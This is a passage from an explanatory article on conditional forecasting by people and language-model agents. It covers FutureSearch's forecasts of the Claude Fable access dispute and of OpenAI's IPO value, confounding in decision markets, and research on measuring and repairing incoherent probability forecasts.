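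In 2024, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute proposed that forecasting platforms accept such functions, which he called *scorable functions*, as entries. The tournament organiser would specify the inputs and the output. For example, a function might have to return a distribution for US inflation in any month from January 2024 to December 2026, given the central bank's interest rate and the unemployment rate. Forecasters would submit code based on data, intuition or both, and the platform would run it on the input values that occurred and score the results.

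Unlike a stream of separate forecasts, a function shows readers what the forecaster expects under conditions that have not occurred yet, and lets them inspect the reasoning in the code. One function can also call another, so a model of lifetime earnings could use someone else's model of salaries. But writing a function takes more skill than typing in a probability, and a platform has to run strangers' code, pay for the computing and keep old functions working. A function's forecasts for 100 and 200 hours can also be incoherent, just as a person's can, unless it computes both from one joint distribution.

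Gooen has since become much less enthusiastic because of progress in language models. He now guesses that people will ask a language model for a forecast when they need one, and that the model will work out most of it then. Evaluators could then rate the whole language model as if it were one very general function. He still thinks language models could usefully write scorable functions in some cases.

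A fixed function returns the same answer to the same question every time, which a language model may not. FutureSearch reports that when its agents handled questions one at a time, they often gave a different number an hour later, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to more than 100%.

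## Can language-model agents supply the conditional forecasts?

A copula treats every pair of quantities the same way, regardless of their subject. A planner can instead put each conditional question to a language-model agent, a program that searches for evidence, writes out its reasoning and returns a probability or a distribution. The agent can use facts that a copula's formula doesn't contain. But it researches each question separately, so somebody has to make the answers consistent afterwards.

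Dan Schwarz, who helps build the forecaster at FutureSearch, tried this in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both offline worldwide. Fable had been released three days earlier. Schwarz wanted to know when Americans would get Fable back, which he thought depended on why the government had acted.

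### Four possible causes and 33 questions

FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) considers four explanations and treats them as mutually exclusive:

- Officials made an honest mistake. They took an ordinary way around Fable's safeguards for a serious threat.
- The model was dangerous in anyone's hands.
- The government feared that foreign adversaries would get access.
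- The government wanted leverage over Anthropic, which it was already fighting in court.

Schwarz began with three causes, then split "danger" into foreign access and dangerous capability because they call for different remedies. Shutting out foreigners makes sense if the worry is who uses the model, but it does little about a model that is just as dangerous when Americans use it. He therefore gave foreign access a much higher probability than dangerous capability.

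He settled on 33 important questions, some unconditional and some conditional on each cause. For one of them, the agent had to assume that the cause was a justified fear of foreign access. It gave a median return date of July 9 (FutureSearch, 2026). The agent explained that Anthropic could satisfy the government by checking users' nationality, and that a policy allowing Anthropic to ask for identity documents would take effect on July 8. A copula fitted to a few anchors could not have used that date.

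These were some of the forecasts on June 23, after two updates:

| Supposed cause | Probability of the cause | Median return for US users | Chance that Fable returns weakened | Chance of a negotiated compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 10% | July 3 | 14% | 45% |
| Dangerous capability | 8% | September 18 | 58% | 49% |
| Foreign access | 30% | July 9 | 21% | 54% |
| Political leverage | 52% | July 9 | 22% | 49% |
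| All causes combined | 100% | About July 10 | 24% | 50% |

The percentages in the last row follow from the rule of total probability, with four cases instead of two. For a compromise, the sum is 0.10 × 45% + 0.08 × 49% + 0.30 × 54% + 0.52 × 49% = 50%.

Dates take more care, because the median of a blend is not the average of the medians. Averaging them would give July 14, since the September date pulls the result back by several days despite its 8% weight. The correct method is to add up the chances of a return by each day t:

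P(back by t) = Σ P(cause) × P(back by t if cause).

Foreign access and political leverage each give a 50% chance by July 9, so together they contribute 0.82 × 50% = 41 percentage points to the combined chance. An honest mistake has an earlier median, so its chance by then is between 50% and 100%, which adds 5 to 10 points. Dangerous capability has a later median and adds at most 4. The total is between 46% and 55%, so the combined median must be close to July 9. FutureSearch used the full distributions and got July 10.

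FutureSearch's forecaster also answered the question directly, without supposing any cause. Its median, as of June 20, was July 2 (FutureSearch, 2026). No weighting of the June 23 forecasts could produce that date, because a blend's median can't be earlier than the earliest median that goes into it, which was July 3. Schwarz thought the direct forecast depended on a quick deal that had not happened. He preferred the blend and published July 9.

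He reconciled the other forecasts by hand too. He had Claude compare them in pairs and point out dates, probabilities and explanations that were inconsistent. Then he changed some numbers himself and reran other questions with more research. He had a preliminary automatic method but did not trust it enough to use it. Eventually he found no more contradictions in spot checks, though he could not say how well the process had worked. He had also adjusted the model to bring the outcomes closer to his own views, so the final set is partly a human forecast.

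### What happened to Fable

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 30 announcement that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored access to Fable globally.

| Forecast | Median return for US users | Days after the actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Published June 18 | July 12 | 11 |
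| Published June 20 | July 7 | 6 |
| Published June 23 | July 9 | 8 |
| Four causes combined, June 23 | July 10 | 9 |
| Direct question, June 20 | July 2 | 1 |

Asking the question directly gave the closest forecast, and the work on causes moved the forecast away from the right date. Prediction markets also did better than FutureSearch at first. Before June 19 they gave a 57–58% chance of a return by July 1, which earns a Brier score of about 0.18 if July 1 itself counts. FutureSearch's 29% on June 23 scores 0.50. By the evening of June 25 the two main markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, had fallen to about 30%. FutureSearch remarked that they had come back to its number, but the fall made them less accurate. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, a commentary on the dispute, reports that the odds recovered to 60% after a fall.

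One case cannot show which method is better. Events with a 29% chance happen often, and Fable could have stayed offline for another week if one politician had changed their mind.

The forecast for customers outside the United States was less accurate. FutureSearch gave them about a 5% chance of getting Fable back by July 1 and thought they might well wait until 2027. They got it back on the same day as Americans. The agents had forecast each group of users separately, and under all four causes they predicted that Americans would get it back first. FutureSearch had called this a useful consistency check, but the same forecaster produced all four answers from the same reading of the order, so a single mistake could affect all of them.

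FutureSearch says it did well on three of its four main calls, all except foreign access. Its grade for predicting a compromise is disputable, because the compromise it forecast kept foreign access limited, whereas Anthropic introduced a new safety classifier and the government restored access for everyone. In its grading, FutureSearch also did not determine which of the four causes was the true one, so nobody can yet say which of the four conditional dates to score.

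### OpenAI's market value with and without a step change

Schwarz assembled the Fable forecast from many separate runs. FutureSearch also sells a tool that answers a question under a condition and under its opposite in a single run. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* claims that this keeps the two answers coherent with each other and describes the unconditional forecast as a blend of them.

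The company has used it to forecast OpenAI's market value 90 days after its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. The forecast depends on whether OpenAI first releases a *step-change* model, one that leads most major AI benchmarks for four consecutive weeks. In November 2026, FutureSearch gave quantiles for the value with such a model (FutureSearch, 2026) and without one (FutureSearch, 2026). The last column of the table blends the two forecasts with weights of 38% and 62% respectively, treating the value as lognormal between neighbouring quantiles.

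| Quantile | With a step-change model | Without one | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.75 trillion | $0.65 trillion | $0.69 trillion |
| 25% | $1.05 trillion | $0.95 trillion | $0.98 trillion |
| 50% | $1.48 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1.32 trillion |
| 75% | $2.05 trillion | $1.65 trillion | $1.81 trillion |
| 90% | $2.85 trillion | $2.25 trillion | $2.50 trillion |

The weights come from FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026). Asking directly for the chance of a step-change model before the IPO gave 28%. A forecast of when the model would arrive gave 36%, and another that covered every date in a single run gave 38% by October 2027, the median date of the IPO. FutureSearch used the 38%. Using the probability at a single date is a shortcut, because the IPO could come much earlier or later than the median. The same forecast gives 26% by mid-2027 and 46% by the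 end of 2027.

FutureSearch reports an expected value of $1.34 trillion, but this is a weighted average of two medians (0.38 × $1.48 trillion + 0.62 × $1.25 trillion). The median of the blended distribution is slightly lower, at about $1.32 trillion. Its mean is about $1.5 trillion if both distributions are roughly lognormal, because a few very high values pull the mean up. The weights hardly matter in this case, since using 28% instead of 38% lowers the average of the medians by only $23 billion.

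If an unconditional forecast is a blend of these two, its median must lie between $1.25 trillion and $1.48 trillion. FutureSearch does not seem to have published a separate unconditional forecast of the 90-day value, but it explains the step-change case by saying that the condition adds 15–30% to an "unconditional baseline". If the $1.48 trillion median includes that premium, the baseline is between $1.14 trillion and $1.29 trillion. Most of that range is below $1.25 trillion, so no blend could produce it. Even the smallest premium, 15%, would require a weight of about 21% on the step-change case, and the weight FutureSearch used gives a premium of 12%. FutureSearch may be using "baseline" loosely, but if it means a median, the set of forecasts is not coherent.

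Both explanations also end by reporting a small adjustment to fit related questions, upwards for the case with a step-change model and downwards for the case without. Reconciliation therefore accounts for part of the 18% gap between the two medians. The gap was 66% in an earlier version, FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios for OpenAI's IPO*, where the medians were $1.33 trillion and $0.80 trillion.

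A later forecast, of OpenAI's value at the end of its first day of trading, passes the blend test. FutureSearch (2026) divides the future by when AI systems surpass the best human scientists:

| AI surpasses the best human scientists | Weight | Median value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2027 | 12% | $3.83 trillion | $1.48–9.93 trillion |
| Between mid-2027 and mid-2028 | 19% | $2.35 trillion | $0.90–7.43 trillion |
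| Not by mid-2028 | 69% | $1.30 trillion | $0.60–2.53 trillion |

FutureSearch gives the blend a median of $1.55 trillion, below the $1.80 trillion average of the three cases' medians. The $1.55 trillion median is about right, because lognormals fitted to the three cases give chances of about 11%, 29% and 63% that the value is below it, and the weighted average of those chances is 50%. FutureSearch computed this forecast as a blend, so passing the test shows only that the arithmetic is sound.

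OpenAI had not gone public by late November 2026, so none of these forecasts has an outcome yet. Anthropic went public on November 19, and FutureSearch's *Anthropic and OpenAI IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026) reports that the company was worth $1.28 trillion at the close of that day's trading. FutureSearch's median forecast had been $1.81 trillion, and the actual value was barely above its 10% quantile of $1.26 trillion.

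### Learning that an event happened and making it happen

OpenAI's managers could not conclude from these forecasts that releasing a step-change model before the IPO would add $230 billion to the company's value. The forecasts compare futures in which the model arrives before the IPO with futures in which it does not, and those futures differ in other ways. For example, a later IPO leaves more time for the model to arrive, but also for revenue to grow.

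The word "if" can refer to learning that something happened or to making it happen. The two give different answers when the event carries news about its causes. In the earlier example, R (AI systems doing most of the research at some leading company by the end of 2029) had a 50% chance if H happened (a 100-hour time horizon by the end of 2028) and a 10% chance if it did not. Suppose that H has no effect on R at all, and that the surge of investment mentioned earlier drives both. (**These numbers are invented.**)

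| | Chance | Chance of H | Chance of R, with or without H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge of investment | 50% | 90% | 66% |
| No surge | 50% | 30% | 2% |

These numbers reproduce the expert's three answers exactly. The chance of H is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Learning that H happened raises the chance of a surge from 50% to 45 ÷ 60 = 75%, which makes the chance of R 0.75 × 66% + 0.25 × 2% = 50%. Learning that H did not happen lowers the chance of a surge to 12.5%, which makes the chance of R 10%.

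Suppose a government prevents H by banning systems with such long horizons, and does nothing about investment. The chance of a surge is still 50%, so the chance of R is still 34%. Statisticians write this probability as P(R | do(not H)), to distinguish it from the 10% for P(R | not H). If H itself caused the difference, the ban would reduce the chance of R to 10%. The expert's answers are the same in both cases, so the planner also needs to ask about causes.

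This is the basis of an objection to *decision markets*, in which people bet on what will follow from each of several options and get their money back on the options not chosen. The economist Robin Hanson calls governing with such markets futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines the chair of Tesla's board using them to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders may think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they may also have heard that the chair hates Musk and might wreck Tesla to hurt him. A firing would suggest the rumour is true, so the share price conditional on a firing could be lower than if he stayed, even though the firing itself would help. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, makes the same point with a North Korean leader whose survival affects both an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

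Promising to follow the market does not remove the problem. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Someone will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other. If traders expect to find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B carries almost no risk. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund. Traders will therefore pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads, and they did so when Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market.

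Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices in such cases are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives and then somebody decides. Organisers can avoid it by letting people with the decision-maker's information trade and by announcing the decision just before making it. They can also make some decisions at random or, if the timing is uncertain, hold a market before each possible decision with "wait" as one of the options. In Bailey's market, prices reflected the true odds by the close, after the organiser had revealed what coin B was.

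The same remedy works for a forecaster without a market. If the forecaster already has all the information behind a choice, learning the choice adds no information. Schwarz therefore recommends that AI forecasters condition only on facts about the present or on decisions that the person asking can make now. The OpenAI forecasts do not meet this standard, but the Fable forecast did, because the government's motive was already fixed and Schwarz only wanted to know what to expect on learning it. FutureSearch says its separate tool for choices forecasts the result of each option under explicit assumptions about intervention.

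Schwarz's rule would exclude many forecasts planners want, including the one for R if H happens. These forecasts are still useful as warnings. A government that sees a 100-hour horizon in 2028 can take it as a sign that automated research is more likely, whatever the reason for the link.

### Has anyone tested conditional forecasts?

Schwarz wrote in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, nobody had ever evaluated the accuracy of conditional forecasts, whether by people or by AI systems. He asked one superforecaster to read the agents' answers, who thought they looked very good. He also cited forecasting benchmarks as evidence that the best AI forecasts are about as good as a human crowd's, but that evidence is about AI forecasts in general, not conditional ones. No direct test of agents' conditional forecasts seems to have appeared since.

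The nearest result is indirect, because it comes from an experiment that did not score conditional forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared how accurately language models forecast with different prompts, aiming for 19,000 forecasts from each model. Forecasts were less accurate with "Conditional Odds-Ratio", a prompt written by a superforecaster, than with the control prompt. It was the only prompt with a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. Newer models may respond differently.

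A direct test could use *pastcasting*, which means forecasting questions that have already resolved, using only information from before they did. A researcher would collect pairs of related questions and ask an agent for the chance of the second event, first without a condition and then assuming the actual outcome of the first. If the agent understands the link, its conditional forecasts should have the lower average Brier score. If the pairs were linked as strongly as H and R and the agent's probabilities were accurate, the average scores would be 0.186 with the condition and 0.224 without it, as calculated earlier. Because chance could easily hide that difference in a small sample, the test would need about 65 independent pairs for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, and far more if the links were weaker. The researcher could also score forecasts from a copula or a Bayesian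 network on the same pairs to see whether the agent does better.

The conditions would have to be events that people can verify, such as a company releasing a certain model before its IPO. A claim that the order of June 12 was mainly political probably would not qualify unless records or testimony from the officials involved settled it.

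## How are contradictions in a set of forecasts found and measured?

Contradictions can appear whenever a set of forecasts does not come from a single joint distribution. An expert may answer more questions than the model needs, agents may research related questions separately, or somebody may adjust one number by hand. A planner with such a set can run the following checks. (**The numbers are invented**, and every example fails its check. H is again a 100-hour time horizon by the end of 2028, and R is AI systems doing most of the research at some leading company by the end of 2029.)

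| Check | What must hold | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 70% that OpenAI goes public by the end of 2027, 40% that it does not |
| Implication | If A cannot happen without B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 30% that AI systems do all the research at some company by 2030, 25% that they do most of it |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the Boole–Fréchet bounds | 60% for H, 34% for R, 38% for both |
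| Disjunction | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 20% that the US licenses AI training, 15% that the EU does, 40% that at least one does |
| Conditional times condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 50% that a licensing law passes, 70% that a company sues if it does, 42% that both happen |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) | 60% for H, 50% for R if H, 10% for R if not H, 25% for R |
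| Order across levels | A higher level is no likelier by the same date | 60% for a 100-hour horizon by the end of 2028, 65% for 200 hours |
| Order across dates | A level is no less likely to have been reached by a later date | 60% for a 100-hour horizon by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 |

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each a 50% chance of being the first company to build an Automated Coder. Only one company can be first, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Any two of them add up to exactly 100%, so every pairwise check passes. But all three add up to 150%, so no joint distribution can produce them.

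Checking groups of three would catch this case but miss others. With four companies at 33% each, any three forecasts add up to only 99%, but all four add up to 132%. A complete test uses the linear programme described earlier to check whether any joint distribution satisfies all the forecasts. The number of combinations can double with every added event, so for large sets a planner may have to test only the groups most likely to conflict.

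Threshold forecasts are easier to check. For 20 levels of the record time horizon at 10 dates, we only need to compare each forecast with its neighbours, which takes 370 comparisons. If no neighbours contradict each other, at least one joint distribution fits all 200 forecasts. We can construct one by drawing a single random percentile and taking the horizon at that percentile for every date, which ensures that the record never falls. This distribution would give the same overconfident conditional forecasts as the simple doubling-time model, but its existence proves that the 200 forecasts are consistent.

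Contradictions also arise when different forecasters answer different parts of a question. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), four language models were each given a different sector and forecast whether the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from it. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no model knew about the other three questions, and the probabilities added up to 250%.

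Kotawala measures such a contradiction by the distance between the forecasts and the nearest coherent set. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts. For the three companies at 50%, the nearest coherent set gives each a third, so each forecast changes by about 0.167 and the distance is √(3 × 0.167²), or about 0.29. For the four sectors, the distance is 0.75.

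In the main experiment, Kotawala first made each model's own answers coherent, then took the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. For sets of outcomes on Polymarket, 94% of the combinations were incoherent. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98% were incoherent, though the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

Contradictions remained in all 20 sets when a language model chose which model should answer each question, which is less artificial than random assignment. Telling the models that the outcomes' probabilities had to add up to 100%, and showing them each other's answers, reduced the average distance from 0.52 to 0.30.

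A planner can avoid this problem by asking every forecaster every question and averaging the answers. If each forecaster's unconditional forecasts are coherent, the averages are too, but the medians may not be. For example, if three experts are each certain that a different one of three companies will be first, the median forecast for every company is 0%.

### Turning a contradiction into a sure profit

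Another measure of a contradiction is how much a trader could make from it. In the licensing example from the table, suppose the forecaster will buy or sell contracts at the stated probabilities. A contract pays $1 if its event happens, so a contract on "both", meaning the law passes and a company sues, costs 42 cents. A conditional bet on a lawsuit costs 70 cents. It pays $1 if the law passes and a company sues, pays nothing if the law passes and nobody sues, and refunds the 70 cents if the law does not pass.

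The forecasts imply a 0.50 × 0.70 = 35% chance of both events, but the forecaster has said 42%. The trader makes three trades:

| Trade | Now | Law and lawsuit | Law, no lawsuit | No law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the conditional bet | −$0.70 | +$1.00 | 0 | +$0.70 |
| Sell 0.7 of a "no law" contract at 50 cents | +$0.35 | 0 | 0 | −$0.70 |
| Sell one "both" contract | +$0.42 | −$1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +$0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

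The first two trades cost 35 cents and together pay $1 if both events happen and nothing otherwise. This is the same payoff as the "both" contract, which the forecaster will buy for 42 cents, so the trader keeps 7 cents whatever happens. If the forecaster had put "both" at 30%, the trader could have reversed all three trades and made 5 cents.

Such a set of trades is called an *arbitrage*, or a *Dutch book* when the prices are somebody's stated beliefs. One exists if and only if the forecasts are incoherent. In the example with three companies, a trader sells all three contracts for a total of $1.50 and pays out at most $1.

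The largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a set of forecasts is a useful measure of their incoherence, even if nobody trades. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use linear programmes to calculate this profit for a language model's forecasts. They tested forecasts of events based on stock returns and found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the incoherence tenfold. The method doesn't require known outcomes, so a planner could use it today on forecasts for 2035.

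### How large a contradiction counts

Real forecasts almost never satisfy the rules exactly. One reason is rounding, since three equally likely outcomes each rounded to 33% add up to 99%. But rounding cannot explain the licensing example. If the forecaster rounded every answer to the nearest percentage point, the product of the first two unrounded answers is between 34.4% and 35.6%, well below 41.5%, the lowest number that rounds to 42%. Another reason is noise, since a language model may give 48% in one run and 50% in the next.

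Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, propose two measures that allow for this. Their *arbitrage measure* imagines a market maker whose prices move as the trader buys and sells, which keeps the profit finite. Moving an event's price from p to q earns the trader ln(q ÷ p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee. If a forecaster gives a to an event and b to its complement, it is

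−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is about 0.0001 for 50% and 51%, and about 0.01 for 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure.

Their *frequentist measure* compares the contradiction with the noise expected from a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happens. For an event and its complement, it is

|a + b − 1| ÷ √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

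The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Forecasts fail if the result exceeds 0.129, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time for a forecaster who runs 400 simulations. Paleka and colleagues chose 400 to set the test's strictness, without estimating how noisy any particular model is. A planner can estimate a model's noise by asking it the same question several times.

Both measures penalise the same gap more heavily near 0 or 1:

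| Forecasts | Gap | Arbitrage (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for an event, 60% for its complement | 10 points | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 89% for an event, 1% for its complement | 10 points | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| The licensing law and lawsuit | 7 points | 0.005 | 0.108 |
| 0.1% and 1% for the same event in different words | 0.9 points | 0.005 | 0.083 |

In the first row, the complement's 60% implies a 40% chance of the event, so the event's odds are either 1 to 1 or 2 to 3. In the second row, the odds are either about 8 to 1 or 99 to 1. This disagreement is much bigger, and someone who bets or buys insurance at the wrong odds could lose far more.

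The last two rows are within tolerance. One is a 7-point contradiction in the middle of the range, which a trader could still profit from at fixed prices. The other is a tenfold disagreement about a very small risk, which is more worrying for anyone forecasting AI catastrophes. A planner who cares about such risks should also compare the forecasts as ratios.

### Ten checks on language models

Paleka and colleagues used these measures to find out whether contradictions reveal anything about accuracy. They started with three sets of questions:

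- 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets, resolving between May and August 2024
- 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles, resolving in July and August 2024
- about 900 that a language model invented, resolving by or in 2028, whose answers nobody knows yet.

GPT-4o then combined the questions into logically related groups. For example, it took one question about a US law on AI in energy management and another about a national AI policy in Canada, and wrote a third about whether both would happen before 2028. To avoid absurd combinations, a language model rated how relevant the questions in each of 2,000 candidate pairs were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated pairs for each check. In a separate call, a language model rejected groups that lacked the intended logical structure.

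The forecasters were 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Most answered 500 groups of questions for each of ten checks, seeing one question at a time. The table shows the share of groups that o1-mini failed on the arbitrage measure, and the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A positive correlation means that forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate.

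| Check | o1-mini failed, platform questions | o1-mini failed, news questions | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same event in different words | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disjunction | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
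| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional times condition | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with a chain of two conditions | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The two checks that multiply conditional forecasts track accuracy best overall. One possible reason is that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including the complement and total-probability checks. That forecaster fails only the two multiplication checks and the one that splits "A or B" into parts, and these three correlate most strongly with accuracy on the news questions. So a cautious forecaster with no understanding of how the events are related could do well on most of the other checks.

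These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, some of which used the same model with different prompts. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. Even so, a general test of knowledge predicted accuracy less well than the consistency checks did. Its error rate had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for all the consistency checks combined.

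#### ArbitrageForecaster

The arbitrage calculation also gives the prices at which the trader would stop trading, and these are consistent forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives 70% and 40% to two wordings of the same event, the trader moves both to 55.5%. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which uses these prices to revise a model's forecasts. Given a question, it writes related ones, gets the model's forecasts for all of them, and returns the consistent forecast for the original question.

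The revised forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster gives about 55% for the original question by combining the first two forecasts, but about 65% for the first paraphrase by combining the last two. Applying the program to its own output reduces such differences, but with all ten checks, one question takes 49 model calls in the first round, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. The researchers estimated that one round would cost 2 cents and four would cost $2,500, so they tried only a few checks.

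The next table shows GPT-4o mini's results on the news questions, first unaided and then with four rounds or repetitions of one check.

| | Unaided | Complement | Different words | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed complement check | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Failed different-words check | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Failed total-probability check | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| Failed conjunction check | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
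| Failed conditional times condition | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Average violation, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each version improved on the check it used, but the complement version became more contradictory overall and less accurate. The total-probability version lowered the average violation on every check and had a slightly better Brier score, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy or on checks it had not used. A planner who repairs forecasts with one rule should therefore retest them with the others.

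### ForecastBench and newer models

ForecastBench, a benchmark that Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, provides another way to check for contradictions. It takes questions from prediction markets and regularly updated datasets, and its original design also paired some of them. For a pair such as H and R, a forecaster gives the chance of both events, of each without the other, and of neither. These four forecasts must add up to 100%. "Both" and "H without R" must also add up to the forecaster's separate forecast for H, and "both" and "R without H" to the forecast for R. Each combination eventually resolves, so researchers can also score the same forecasts for accuracy.

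Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, later tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool on ForecastBench questions. Another model wrote the complement of each question, a full set of alternative outcomes, and a series of progressively broader events. The probabilities of a question and its complement should add up to 100%. The average squared error in their total was 0.047, equivalent to every total being 78% or 122%. For the sets of alternatives, it was 0.224, equivalent to totals of 53% or 147%.

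Noise accounts for only part of the violations. Averaging ten runs on each question cut violations for complements and alternatives by 42% and those for ordered events by 53%. If independent noise had caused all the violations, averaging would have cut them by at least two thirds.

Asking the questions in one chat makes a bigger difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 groups of related questions. With each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had contradictions in most groups. The share of groups with a contradiction fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to a single group for the smaller Gemma 4, when all of a group's questions were in one chat. That chat contained the model's earlier answers, so the model may have adjusted later numbers to fit them without any better understanding of the events. A planner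 could request the whole set of forecasts in one chat, then repeat the request in several new chats to see how much the answers vary.

Recent models follow some rules much better than others. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But when probabilities should have only risen or only fallen, Opus put 29% of forecasts in the wrong order and Sonnet 33%. Across ten languages, Sonnet broke the first rule only in Japanese, in 5% of cases, while its rate of ordering errors ranged from 29% to 39%. Forecasts for a series of thresholds may therefore be out of order if a model is asked for them one at a time.

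*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested how well seven frontier models follow the rule of total probability. The most coherent model did about 4.5 times better than the least coherent, and longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. Persistent contradictions were confined to particular questions and were a sign that the model's answer was wrong. A planner who finds one should recheck the evidence on that question before adjusting the numbers.

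## Does making forecasts consistent make them more accurate?

Suppose an expert gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. (These numbers are invented, as are those in later examples that name no source.) The standard repair is *projection*, which replaces the forecasts with the coherent set that minimizes the sum of squared changes, here 50% and 50%. If the event happens, the original forecasts have a summed Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.52, and the repaired ones score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If it doesn't happen, the two terms swap and the totals are the same. The expert's score improves by 0.02 either way, although the expert has learned nothing about the event.

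The reason is easiest to see on a graph with the forecast for the event on one axis and the forecast for its opposite on the other. The only possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. The move from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is at a right angle to the line. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the original forecast to either outcome is the squared length of the move plus the squared distance from the new forecast to that outcome, or 0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50.

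With more events there are more axes, and the coherent sets fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. The angle at the nearest point is then at least 90 degrees, so projection lowers the total by at least the squared distance moved. De Finetti worked this out for the Brier score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended it to every proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best when forecasters state what they believe. For any incoherent set, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. No other set is sure to beat a coherent one in this way, so the argument gives no reason to change forecasts further once they are coherent. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the result doesn't require the total score to be a sum of scores for each question.

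### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the total score over the set, so individual forecasts can get worse. When the event in the first example happens, its own forecast drops from 60% to 50% and its Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The total improves only because the score for the opposite event improves by more. A planner who needs only one forecast from the set therefore can't be sure that repair will make that forecast more accurate.

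The gain can also be tiny, because it depends on the square of the distance from coherence. The four separate forecasts of the largest AI IPO were at a distance of 0.75, so repairing them must lower their total score by at least 0.56. For Kotawala's panel with newer models, the average distance was 0.072. Repairing a set at that distance guarantees a reduction of only about 0.005 in the total score for all its forecasts.

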